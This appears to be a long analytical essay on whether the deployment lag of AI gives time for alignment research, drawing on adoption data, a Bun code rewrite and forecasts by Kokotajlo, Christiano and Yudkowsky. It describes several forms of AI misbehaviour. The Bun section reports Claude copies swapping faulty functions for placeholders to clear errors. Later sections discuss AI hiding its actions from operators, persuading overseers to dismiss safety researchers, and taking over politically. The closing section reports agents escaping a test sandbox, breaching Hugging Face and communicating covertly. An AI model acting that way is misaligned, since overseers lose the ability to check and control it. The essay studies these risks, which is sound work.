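Lags differ widely across the economy, which an overall average doesn't show. Census figures by industry, which *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reproduces, show that information-intensive industries lead in AI adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinical work, and training for doctors.

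These two ranges overlap, but the coding figure is measured from the release of a usable product, while the medical figure is measured from a successful research system. They also end at different points. A programmer can adopt an assistant alone in an afternoon, while widespread use in medicine requires many hospitals to change how they work. The real difference between the sectors is therefore probably larger than the difference between the figures if we measure the time until each sector depends on AI, and harder to state if we measure the time until first use.

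Coding is also the field where researchers can track adoption most closely, because programmers leave records of their work. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for files or recorded changes showing that a coding agent had been used. It dated the first such trace in each of 26,883 projects between January 2025 and late February 2026. Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released its agent Claude Code, and again in mid-May as other companies released theirs. It slowed in the autumn and rose sharply at the start of 2026.

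This is very fast for a tool that changes how people do a skilled job. But a project counts as an adopter after a single trace of agent use, so the figures don't measure how much of the code agents wrote or how carefully anyone checked it. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a survey in which 50.6% of professional developers used AI tools every day, yet 47% distrusted them to some degree and most did not use agents. Agent use is probably higher now, given the rise on GitHub a few months later. Even so, people can use a tool daily well before they trust it to work alone. By one measure, AI has also increased the amount of code people write much more than the number of finished releases.

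Other sectors will take longer. The 2026 report cites a forecasting survey in which experts expected driverless vehicles to still be in limited use in 2030 because of regulation, infrastructure and public resistance. Small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to install AI. If economic integration means that most of the economy depends on AI, these businesses will largely determine when it happens.

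However, that date could be a poor guide to risk. Software runs much of the rest of the economy, and the software industry also builds AI. If coding agents are among the first systems that firms stop checking closely, the lag in software may matter far more for safety than the lag in dentistry or construction.

### A curve through two points

Researchers often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Zvi Griliches made it standard in 1957 with a study of how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn. In its simplest form:

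**s(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))**

Here *s* is the share of firms that have adopted the technology at time *t*, *t₀* is the date when half of them have, and *k* sets the speed. Adoption starts slowly because there are few adopters to learn from. It is fastest at the halfway point, then slows as fewer firms are left to adopt.

The formula can be rearranged so that the curve becomes a straight line:

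**ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = k(t − t₀)**

With the Census share of 18% in November 2025, the left-hand side is ln(0.18 ÷ 0.82), or −1.516. With 22% in July 2026, it is ln(0.22 ÷ 0.78), or −1.266. The value rose by 0.25 in eight months, so *k* is about 0.376 a year. Half of firms have adopted when the value reaches zero, which requires a further rise of 1.266. At 0.376 a year, that takes about 3.4 years, so the curve reaches half of firms in late 2029 and 90% in about 2035.

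Small differences in the inputs change these dates a lot. The Census shares are rounded, and the simple formula assumes that every firm eventually adopts.

| Assumption | k per year | Time from July 2026 until half of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of exactly 18% and 22% | 0.38 | 3.4 years |
| Shares of 17.5% and 22.5% | 0.47 | 2.6 years |
| Shares of 18.5% and 21.5% | 0.28 | 4.6 years |
| Exactly 18% and 22%, but only 60% of firms ever adopt | 0.45 | 4.8 years |

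An error of half a percentage point at each end is enough to move the halfway date by two years. A logistic curve can be fitted exactly to any two points that rise over time, so the good fit isn't evidence that adoption follows one. *k* is also unlikely to stay constant. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* suggests that adoption can accelerate sharply once a model becomes good enough to be useful, and the pattern on GitHub fits this.

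A more basic problem is that the Census question counts any use. Griliches could learn a lot from the share of land under hybrid corn because a field planted with it was fully converted, whereas a firm that used a chatbot once in two weeks counts as a user but has hardly changed. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them. The calculation mainly illustrates how soon most firms could be using AI in some way. It gives no date for economic integration, which would come later, perhaps much later.

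### Forecasts of the remaining lag

People who study how organisations change tend to expect a pace between that of the Census curve and that of electrification. James Landay, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told Rivlin he thought AI would take "five to 10 years" to transform organisations, rather than two or three. Rivlin compares this with the internet, which took 10 to 15 years. In an October commentary for *Fortune*, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) expects AI to show up in productivity figures within five to eight years, where computers took fifteen. His estimate deserves less weight because he founded a company that sells AI to businesses and bases part of his confidence on what he sees among its customers.

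These forecasts are mostly about AI that resembles today's. The argument for alignment time depends on how long the lag will be after a much more capable system arrives. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, forecasts this lag in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the diffusion gap as the time from its arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs. The gap includes releasing the system, getting past regulation and training it for particular uses.

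Alexander puts a 25% chance on a diffusion gap of less than three years and a 50% chance on less than ten. He declines to give a 75% figure because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. In the scenario he thinks most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

His median starts from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves this to ten years because AI has so far spread faster than the PC "in nearly every way", including the growth of AI companies' revenue. Bick and colleagues' results only partly support this. They found that generative AI had spread faster than the PC overall but about as fast at work, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Ten years also looks short because the diffusion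 gap ends only when AI does half the jobs, which is a much bigger change than people using PCs in jobs they still do themselves.

On the other side, Alexander argues that an AI able to do most knowledge work could also install itself. He considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a longer gap, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to gaps of more than ten years. But he notes that even Waymo's driverless cars have faced a regulatory delay of only about five years. He also expects AI to prove itself in jobs that need no government approval, which would make approval easier to get elsewhere.

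For someone planning alignment research, the lower end of Alexander's range matters more than the median. If nothing else cuts the time short, a programme that needs three years after AGI would have a one-in-four chance of outlasting the gap, and one that needs ten years would have an even chance. He presents the probabilities as personal judgements and calls the ten-year median "naive", so they are better for testing a plan than for setting its deadline.

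Experts disagree about how fast AGI-level systems would change the economy, and Sarma and colleagues describe two positions. People who expect rapid diffusion point to how quickly the public adopted ChatGPT and to competition between firms and between countries. Above all, like Alexander, they think a highly capable system could remove obstacles to its own use.

People who expect slow diffusion reply that sign-ups are the wrong comparison for deep integration. They expect delays from approval, liability and reorganisation, from the time needed to build robots and factories, and possibly from opposition by workers and voters who feel threatened. Some of them accept that AGI could come soon but still put economic transformation in the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could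 both be right, in which case the lag would be about fifteen years.

Current data do little to settle the dispute. The slow position predicts fast uptake with small measured effects, but the early years of a transformative technology would look the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records the same disagreement over whether deployment gaps will narrow, and warns that policies built on either assumption could go wrong. Sarma and colleagues think it may take systems far more capable than today's to resolve the question, in which case the evidence will arrive only after the lag it measures has begun.

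## Whether highly capable AI would shorten its own lag

The second premise is that very capable AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did. The main reason to doubt it is that adopting a technology is largely knowledge work. Someone has to write the software, train the staff and plan the new way of working, and an AI that can do nearly all knowledge work could do most of that.

### The skilled immigrant

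Critics of Barnett's 2021 post made this point by comparing AGI to an immigrant. An ordinary technology spreads only as fast as people learn to use it and decide to use it. The critics argued that AGI would need neither, because it could do every part of an existing job. An employer could give it the job as they might hire an experienced engineer who has just arrived from abroad, who finds work in weeks. AGI could also start companies, sell their products and use the profits to start more, without waiting for existing firms to adopt it.

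The comparison depends on the difference between a tool and a replacement. Accounting software makes accountants faster, but only once they learn it, and a firm may take years to get the most out of it. If a system can do the accounts by itself, the firm's owner only has to decide whether to use it. Byrnes argues in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* that economics textbooks make AGI harder to think about, starting with the words "labour" and "capital". AGI fits neither word well, since a company could manufacture it like a machine and it could then look for work like a person.

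But people can find work quickly without the economy coming to depend on them. A surgeon who emigrates may be driving a taxi within a month but performing surgery only years later, after passing local exams and working under supervision. The law also treats the surgeon as a person, who can open a bank account, sign a contract and be sued. AI systems have no such legal standing today, so a person or company has to act for them and answer for their mistakes. This requirement may not slow integration much, because one willing owner can set up a firm that AI runs.

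In the most extreme version of the argument, AGI starts firms without anyone asking. An aligned system would start a firm only because someone wanted it to, so in this scenario alignment has already failed and people have lost some control over AI systems.

By the time AGI arrives, firms will probably have used somewhat weaker systems, given them access to records and decided who checks their work. This preparation would shorten the lag after AGI arrives, even if it didn't bring forward the date of full economic integration.

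### What would still take time

A very capable AI would remove some causes of delay almost completely and barely affect others.

| Cause of delay | What the AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Training users | Take instructions in ordinary language, or do the job itself | Very little |
| Writing software | Write it and run the tests | Trying it in real use |
| Redesigning work | Plan the new process, or run a new firm built around it | Old contracts, opposition from staff |
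| Permission and liability | Prepare applications and legal arguments | Trials on patients, votes, court cases |
| Trust | Build up a track record quickly | Evidence about rare or hidden failures |
| Physical construction | Design robots and factories | Building them |
| Computing capacity | Use existing chips more efficiently | Making chips and data centres |

Legal restrictions can delay the use of an AI system that already works. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Anthropic's model Fable was unavailable for a time because the US government imposed export controls. AI Futures Project expects AI to shorten legal delays eventually, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is worrying because some of the officials it influenced would be responsible for checking it.

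Customers may come to trust an AI faster than they would a human employee. A thousand copies working for one day gain nearly three years of experience between them, so customers could soon know how often the AI makes ordinary mistakes. Even with more copies, they would learn much less about whether it behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

AI Futures Project also doubts that AI has to learn slowly in the real world. Driverless cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It concludes that today's AI needs more data than people do, which may change. This is a good answer to the claim that driving takes decades to learn, but a regulator would still have to find out how a new kind of driver fails, however fast it learned. A teenager can get a licence after one short test partly because examiners already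 know what teenage drivers are like.

Computing capacity may be the hardest limit to overcome. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects that AI able to do all remote work will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and that all the data-centre chips Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could together perform about 4 × 10^21. On those figures, the chips matched about four million brains, or one for every 2,000 people alive. He calculates that in twenty years the world could have ten times the computing power of all human brains, if chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and people spend $10 trillion a year on them.

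Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so these numbers could be far too high or far too low. A shortage of chips would also delay some uses much more than others. Erdil mentions the objection that people would use scarce AI to replace the most productive workers first. Four million AI workers are far too few to do the world's office work, but they would be an enormous number of AI researchers or currency traders.

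### Fast users and slow sectors

AI Futures Project argues that people already adopt AI quickly, and that Narayanan and Kapoor miss this because they look at the most cautious users. A hospital that wants a sepsis alarm has to persuade its staff, sign an expensive contract, connect the software to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. The project's post cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. On this view, the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads, and institutions can come to rely on it without deciding to adopt it.

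Like the Census figures, these percentages include people who may use AI very little, but they suggest that approval procedures mostly hold back official use. A hospital can't test a tool for safety if it doesn't know its doctors are using it.

The post also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. When the Trump administration announced tariffs in April 2025, several news outlets reported that AI might have produced the figures, because four popular models suggested the same method when asked. The government denies it. Whether or not this happened, an official could have got such a formula in a single session, which would hardly register in a survey of working hours.

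AI Futures Project mostly cares about adoption by AI companies, government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers in 2025. The organization accepts that industry will face more obstacles, especially where it needs robots and rebuilt factories, but thinks AI will help overcome them.

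*Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, by the economist Tyler Cowen, argued for slow change in February 2025. When one sector becomes more productive, its products get cheaper, and people spend a larger share of their money on whatever hasn't improved. AI's success in some sectors would therefore make slow ones, many of them run or subsidised by government, a larger part of the economy. Cowen gives university faculty senates as an example of how slowly institutions change.

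Cowen also argues that people will hold AI back more as it gets better. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for the US drug regulator to approve the drugs. In many teams, the weakest member determines what the team achieves. Cowen expects that member to be a human quite soon, so much of the AI's extra intelligence will go to waste. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2%, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than without AI. In a talk on life after AGI, he said that absorbing strong AI would take less time than the forty years electricity needed, but "not just a year or two".

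The argument about weak team members depends on the humans staying on the team. The more a slow colleague delays the work, the more a firm gains by removing them, and sometimes that colleague's job is to check what the AI does. Cowen could be right about the whole economy while AI Futures Project is right about the users it cares about. A country whose hospitals and schools hardly change could still have AI companies and a military that depend on AI, and we would learn very little about them from a growth rate of 2.5%.

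### Whether AI revenue will keep doubling

Erdil's forecast relies mainly on revenue. He estimates that American jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in wages. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, which would make the world total about $30 trillion, but he reduces this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs. He then estimates that Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

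The answer changes a lot if growth slows down. Suppose revenue has to double seven times, and the first doubling takes one year:

| How growth changes | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Same growth rate throughout | 7 years |
| Growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling | 26 years |
| Growth rate halves with each doubling, so revenue rises in a straight line | 127 years |

Erdil finds something like the middle row most plausible and the straight line clearly too pessimistic. He points to internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. His median estimate for full automation of remote work is about twenty years, and he gives it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

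These twenty years start in 2025 and include the time needed to invent the systems, so they aren't a deployment lag. Erdil's view of feedback is more relevant. He expects AI to speed up economic growth enormously in the end, but only after it has automated much of the economy, because further progress needs chips and real-world data as well as ideas. If he is right, AI can do little to shorten its own lag until most of the lag is over. The skilled-immigrant argument, by contrast, depends on the first capable systems being able to start removing obstacles to their own adoption at once.

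### Eleven days of coding and two months of waiting

Software is a good test of these claims because AI is very good at coding and new software needs no factory. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to translate all of Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines and kept crashing because of mistakes in handling memory. Rust catches many of those mistakes before the program runs.

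*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to the translation, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file and two others checked it for mistakes. Early on, copies working in the same folder interfered with each other's changes. Later, some removed error messages by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders. Sumner dealt with such problems by changing the instructions.

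After 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, and that in practice nobody would have done it. Factory owners kept their shafts and belts for decades because it cost too much to replace a working plant. If AI makes rebuilding this cheap, firms will have less reason to keep old software.

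Bun was an unusually favourable case, though, because its tests already specified in detail what the new version had to do. Few offices have anything similar for their own work. Even with those tests, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. The account also comes from an employee of Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

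Bun's users also didn't get the translation as soon as it was finished. Sumner merged the new code into the main project on 14 May but wasn't yet confident enough to release it. His team did 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous automated testing. Anthropic put the new version into its coding agent, Claude Code, on 17 June, and according to Sumner barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) reported on 19 July that his copy of Claude Code seemed to contain the new version. By then anyone could install a preview, but Bun's latest full release was still the one from 12 May.

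These dates give a rough estimate of how much time AI saved, assuming that a translation by hand would have taken a year and then needed the same period of checking.

| Stage reached | Days with AI | Days by hand | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation finished | 11 | 365 | 33 times |
| In use in Anthropic's own product | 45 | 399 | 9 times |
| Full public release | More than 77 | More than 431 | Less than 5.6 times |

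Although AI did the translation 33 times faster, the public got the benefit less than six times faster. Anthropic had the new version in its own product at least a month before Bun's other users got a full release.

As AI makes writing code faster, reviewing it becomes the bottleneck. Sumner gave most of the reviewing to Claude as well. He read a lot of the code himself, but nobody could carefully read a million new lines in 11 days, so he also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching mistakes. This worked well for ordinary bugs. It would be much less safe with a misaligned model, because the reviewers would be copies of the model that wrote the code and might share its aims. Human review is one of the delays that safety depends on, and it is also one of the easiest for a capable AI to remove.

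Demand could be the next bottleneck. Suppose AI let programmers release three times as much software, all of it well tested. People would still have the same number of hours to use it, so many of the new programs might have few users.

Bun is only one case, but it suggests that the lag for software will be shorter than decades. It also suggests that the lag will be longer than weeks for anything many people rely on, at least while people still want to check it before release.

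### How a long lag could end suddenly

Developers can keep improving their models even when adoption is slow. If firms change little in the meantime, the capability overhang grows every year, and a firm that later decides to catch up has much more to change.

Suppose one freight company adopts each new AI system as it comes out and spends six years learning what kinds of mistakes these systems make, while a competitor waits. In the sixth year the first company halves its prices, and the second has perhaps a year before it runs out of money. The second company immediately installs the newest system, although its staff have never worked with AI, and gives it the same authority that its rival granted step by step over six years. Surveys would have shown slow adoption until almost the end, so anyone who used them to predict how much time was left for alignment work would have overestimated it.

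In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) worries that the US government will end up like the second company. In the surveys she cites, public-sector professionals use AI less than most Americans do, and private-sector job advertisements are four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. This suggests faster adoption, though employees can use chatbots every day without their agency's procedures changing. Government use is also very uneven, with the Defense Department accounting for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts.

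Vaintrob expects the gap between government agencies and companies to widen. Agencies have few technical experts, old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules and many undigitised records. Officials get little reward for trying something new and take the blame if it fails, while companies have to keep up with competitors or go out of business. Even a constant delay can mean a growing gap. If AI's ability on some measure doubles each year, an agency that is always two years behind has 1 unit when companies have 4, and 4 units when companies have 16, so the gap grows from 3 units to 12.

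A crisis or a change in political priorities could then push the government to adopt AI in a hurry. Vaintrob warns that agencies might cut corners and have less time to secure and test the systems or to build their own. They would also start with more capable and probably more independent AI than if they had begun earlier, and might have only a few companies to buy it from. She therefore thinks gradual adoption now is safer than waiting.

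But she doesn't conclude that the government should adopt AI as fast as possible. Whoever controls an agency's AI could use it to influence the agency's decisions. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Government demand would probably attract more investment in AI development, which would leave society less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. Even steady adoption could make officials too comfortable with the risks.

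Vaintrob calls rushed adoption worryingly probable but doesn't put a number on it. A crisis could also slow adoption. Germany sped up the closure of its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and a disaster that people blamed on AI might make governments more cautious in the same way. Rushed adoption seems more likely if AI could help with the crisis, such as a wave of cyberattacks, or if a rival country gains an obvious advantage from AI.

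Vaintrob recommends preparing for a rush, for example by organising teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice. She also argues for a few strong safeguards that are easy to apply, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they need them most. The same applies to alignment work planned for the lag, since a safety test that takes two years is of little use to a government that has decided to install AI by the spring.

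## Which catastrophes wait for economic integration and which do not

The third premise of the argument is that catastrophic harm won't happen until firms and institutions depend on AI. This is true almost by definition for some kinds of harm, since an AI can't black out a country by mismanaging its power grid until someone lets it manage the grid. But a small group that wants to misuse an AI only needs access to one, so a ten-year lag is little help against a catastrophe the group could cause in the second year.

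### The point of no return

In 2020 many forecasters measured the arrival of powerful AI by its effect on economic growth. A common definition of transformative AI was software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded AI Futures Project, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that forecasters should instead forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expected it to be a period rather than a single day. It might come when a developer deploys a misaligned system, when the system finishes training, or years earlier if weaker systems have already done enough damage.

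The point of no return can come well before the harm. Suppose misaligned AI systems quietly gain control of a country's armed forces in 2032 and use them in 2040. Alignment research that succeeds in 2036 would be too late, even though the disaster is still four years away. The time available for alignment work therefore ends at the point of no return, even if nobody notices when it passes.

Kokotajlo's main argument compares two capabilities and two delays. Some AI capabilities would speed up growth once people had deployed them. Others, perhaps different ones, would lead to a point of no return once someone, or the AI itself, had used them. The point of no return comes before faster growth if:

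**date of the dangerous capability + time needed to use it < date of the growth-raising capability + time needed to deploy it**

Suppose AI that could greatly speed up growth exists in 2030 and takes ten years to deploy. Suppose also that AI that could seize control of a major government exists in 2033 and takes a year to do it. The point of no return is then 2034, six years before growth speeds up. If deployment had taken only three years, growth would have sped up in 2033 and given people a year's warning. A longer deployment lag therefore makes it more likely that the point of no return comes first, so slow growth is not a good reason to feel safe.

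Kokotajlo allows that growth could speed up before the point of no return, even years before, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two to happen close together. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios where the point of no return comes first.

His argument is about faster growth, which is different from economic integration. He means growth of something like 9% a year or more. Electricity became essential to American factories without raising growth anywhere near that, so AI could also become essential to most firms before growth reached 9%. A catastrophe might therefore come after integration but before growth accelerates, and the third premise would survive. Testing the premise requires working out how much integration each route to catastrophe needs.

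### Kokotajlo's routes

Kokotajlo describes eight routes and allows for others that nobody has thought of. In one, AI carries out a political or military takeover before it has changed the economy much. This is possible partly because of cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction could secretly draw its power from a single system that costs $1 million a day to run. That is $365 million a year, which is far too much to pay for an accountant's work, but a large government could easily afford it.

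Speeding up economic growth also takes time, because it requires new products, robots and factories, and new firms have to compete with old ones that paid for their equipment long ago. Wars are often quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and Kokotajlo suspects that politics can move faster still. An AI that sought power through war or politics would need influence over a few powerful people or institutions, but it wouldn't need hospitals or shops to adopt it.

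A misaligned AI might not have to take over. Kokotajlo points out that it wins if it neutralises its opponents, since it can then take its time. When he wrote, those opponents would have been a small group of researchers. The AI would only have to convince the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that the researchers were too worried. Many respected people would probably be saying so already.

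In two other routes to catastrophe, people cause most of the damage. A company or government that dismisses the risk could use fairly weak AI to win the argument against those who take it seriously. Or rival superpowers could keep their best AI research to themselves, so that very capable systems existed but were little used in the economy. Either way, AI would matter enormously to a few institutions while surveys of ordinary firms showed slow adoption.

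Destroying things may also be easier than making an economy grow. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could noticeably speed up world growth. AI could increase the number of actors able to cause such a catastrophe. Among the risks, he includes accidents, deliberate attacks by people, and AI systems that threaten a catastrophe as blackmail.

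In his route through persuasion tools, AI would make it much harder for people to reason together about what is true, and so harder to agree on how to make AI safe. This route depends more on adoption, because the tools would need many users or a large audience. But they could reach that audience through the phones and social media people already have, so this route might take much less time than rebuilding a factory did.

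The remaining two routes depend on AI improving very quickly, either because all the important skills arrive together or because AI speeds up research so much that dangerous systems exist before anyone has finished deploying earlier ones. Both mainly challenge the fourth premise, that a more dangerous system won't arrive in the meantime.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He thinks the people Europeans had conquered or surrounded were already past their point of no return. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison and takes seriously an objection to it from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

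The example is good evidence that growth figures can miss a huge transfer of power. It is weaker evidence about a technology that few people have adopted, because by 1700 European states had already spent generations building their navies and trade around ocean-going ships.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so it should raise growth at least somewhat first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate, say, 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then it could probably do enough to cause a point of no return. His reply still allows for a lot of useful automation before that point, which people could see if they looked in the right place. He agrees that the market value of leading AI companies is a much better signal than economic growth.

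### Yudkowsky and Christiano on what people would see first

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. That means growth of about 19% a year, which would be very hard to miss, before growth of 100% a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risk from misaligned AI, responded in a long chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

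Yudkowsky expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. He thinks law and bureaucracy hold growth back more than technology does. Countries could already get much richer by allowing more immigration and house building, but they forbid it, and he expects them to forbid AIs from building houses too. Perfect AI translation would leave most barriers to hiring across borders in place, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

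On this view, an AI strong enough to get around all these obstacles would also be strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions will slow the spread of AI, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects the economy to look normal until the catastrophe, which comes before AI is integrated. He also expects laboratory prototypes to be far more advanced than anything on sale.

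He gives a reason why weaker systems might not provide a warning. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators won't try anything, because they would catch it. An AI that is sure it can hide everything will act, and it might be only slightly more capable than the first. The operators would see perfect behaviour from the weaker AI, so they would have no warning of the disaster the stronger one causes.

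Christiano expects visible economic effects first because he thinks AI will become useful gradually. In the chat, he predicted bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and said they would speed up coding "very significantly before the end times". He guessed that once AI was contributing about as much as human researchers, it would take roughly a year to double its impact, rather than a few weeks.

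In his essay, Christiano also argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have made huge profits by spending half as much on a system that could merely transform it. He therefore expects enormous investment before the most dangerous systems exist, along with rapid growth in chip manufacturing and in the value of AI companies. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano also thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so firms could use each system to speed up the economy before a much better one arrived.

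Yudkowsky thinks the profit argument assumes that people can already align each system they build. A developer who isn't sure the earlier system is aligned might not dare to use it for anything ambitious. He also doubts that half the money buys half the effect. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows to about 22,000 times its starting size.

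So far, coding has gone largely as Christiano expected. Assistants improved in visible steps, and programmers were using them every day long before any AI could take over the world. Yudkowsky has been closer to the truth about the rest of the economy, since most firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on productivity. Neither result shows what will happen with much more capable systems.

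Even if Christiano is right, that isn't enough to defend the third premise. He predicts that people will see large economic effects before a catastrophe, but those effects could appear in software and AI company revenue while hospitals and government offices were still deciding what to buy. Alignment researchers would get a useful warning, but they would have less time than the whole deployment lag.

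Christiano also describes an exception in which slow adoption makes things worse. He thinks a very sudden takeoff is likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day change their minds. AI's unused abilities would have built up in the meantime.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that the rules keeping AI out of housing or medicine probably won't keep it out of safety research. If so, alignment researchers could have very strong tools while the economy hardly changed, provided those tools weren't already dangerous.

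### What each threat needs

The main threats depend on adoption to very different degrees.

| Threat | What it needs | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a few people | Access to a capable system, plus any skills or materials the AI can't supply | No |
| Intrusion into computer systems | A capable system that can reach the internet | No, because the targets are already online |
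| Takeover by a misaligned system | Enough money, computing power, weapons or influence to overcome resistance | Only if the system needs many users to gain that power |
| Loss of human influence through gradual dependence | Firms, governments and voters handing most decisions to AI | Yes |
| Failure of infrastructure run by AI | Operators putting AI in charge of power, payments or hospitals | Yes, but only until each sector adopts it |

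Misuse needs only one user, so slow economic integration does little to delay it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a developer can't easily prevent misuse by training a model to refuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because only the person who combines it with other steps knows its purpose. A developer can still limit misuse by restricting who gets access when it releases the model.

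Computer intrusion by AI doesn't have to wait for the economy to integrate AI, because banks, hospitals and governments have already spent decades moving their records onto connected computers. An AI that can break into those computers can harm an organisation that has never used AI.

Disagreement is greatest over AI takeover. A system would have to wait out much of the lag if it needed to win the trust of thousands of firms before it could act, but not if it could get enough power from its developer's own computers or from one defence ministry. The average rate of adoption is weak evidence about which of these is possible.

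Gradual dependence is different because it consists of integration. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as an open takeover by AI, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms slowly weaken political and economic institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this distinction and think accumulative risks are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human existence. Even if they are wrong, people would have years to study the problem while dependence grew. But it would be hard to notice when dependence had gone too far to reverse, since no single purchase or policy would look decisive.

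Infrastructure failures also depend on economic integration, but sometimes the integration they require can happen quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. This would require wide adoption of one product, which could happen in a few years even if most of the economy took decades to integrate AI. The relevant lag for this threat is therefore the one in the sector concerned.

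### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible. The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test of their hacking ability some time between 11 and 13 July. According to sources cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face published its announcement.

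Hundreds of agents were taking the test, and many reached Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the attack in August and found that the agents, which were supposed to work separately, had communicated and divided up the work. Dubach (2026) counts about 17,600 actions by the agents, which reached five customer datasets. No altered software went out to Hugging Face's users.

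Most importantly for the third premise, no customer was using the model behind the attack. According to OpenAI, the model was one of several research models that began a stage of training in May and June, and the company did not intend to release them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the attack a turning point and the first that AI had "conceived, designed, and executed" (Toner 2026, *Fortune*).

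In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor write that Anthropic has had loss-of-control incidents too. They also mention that OpenAI agents used an old wiki website during testing to communicate with each other, which they were not supposed to do.

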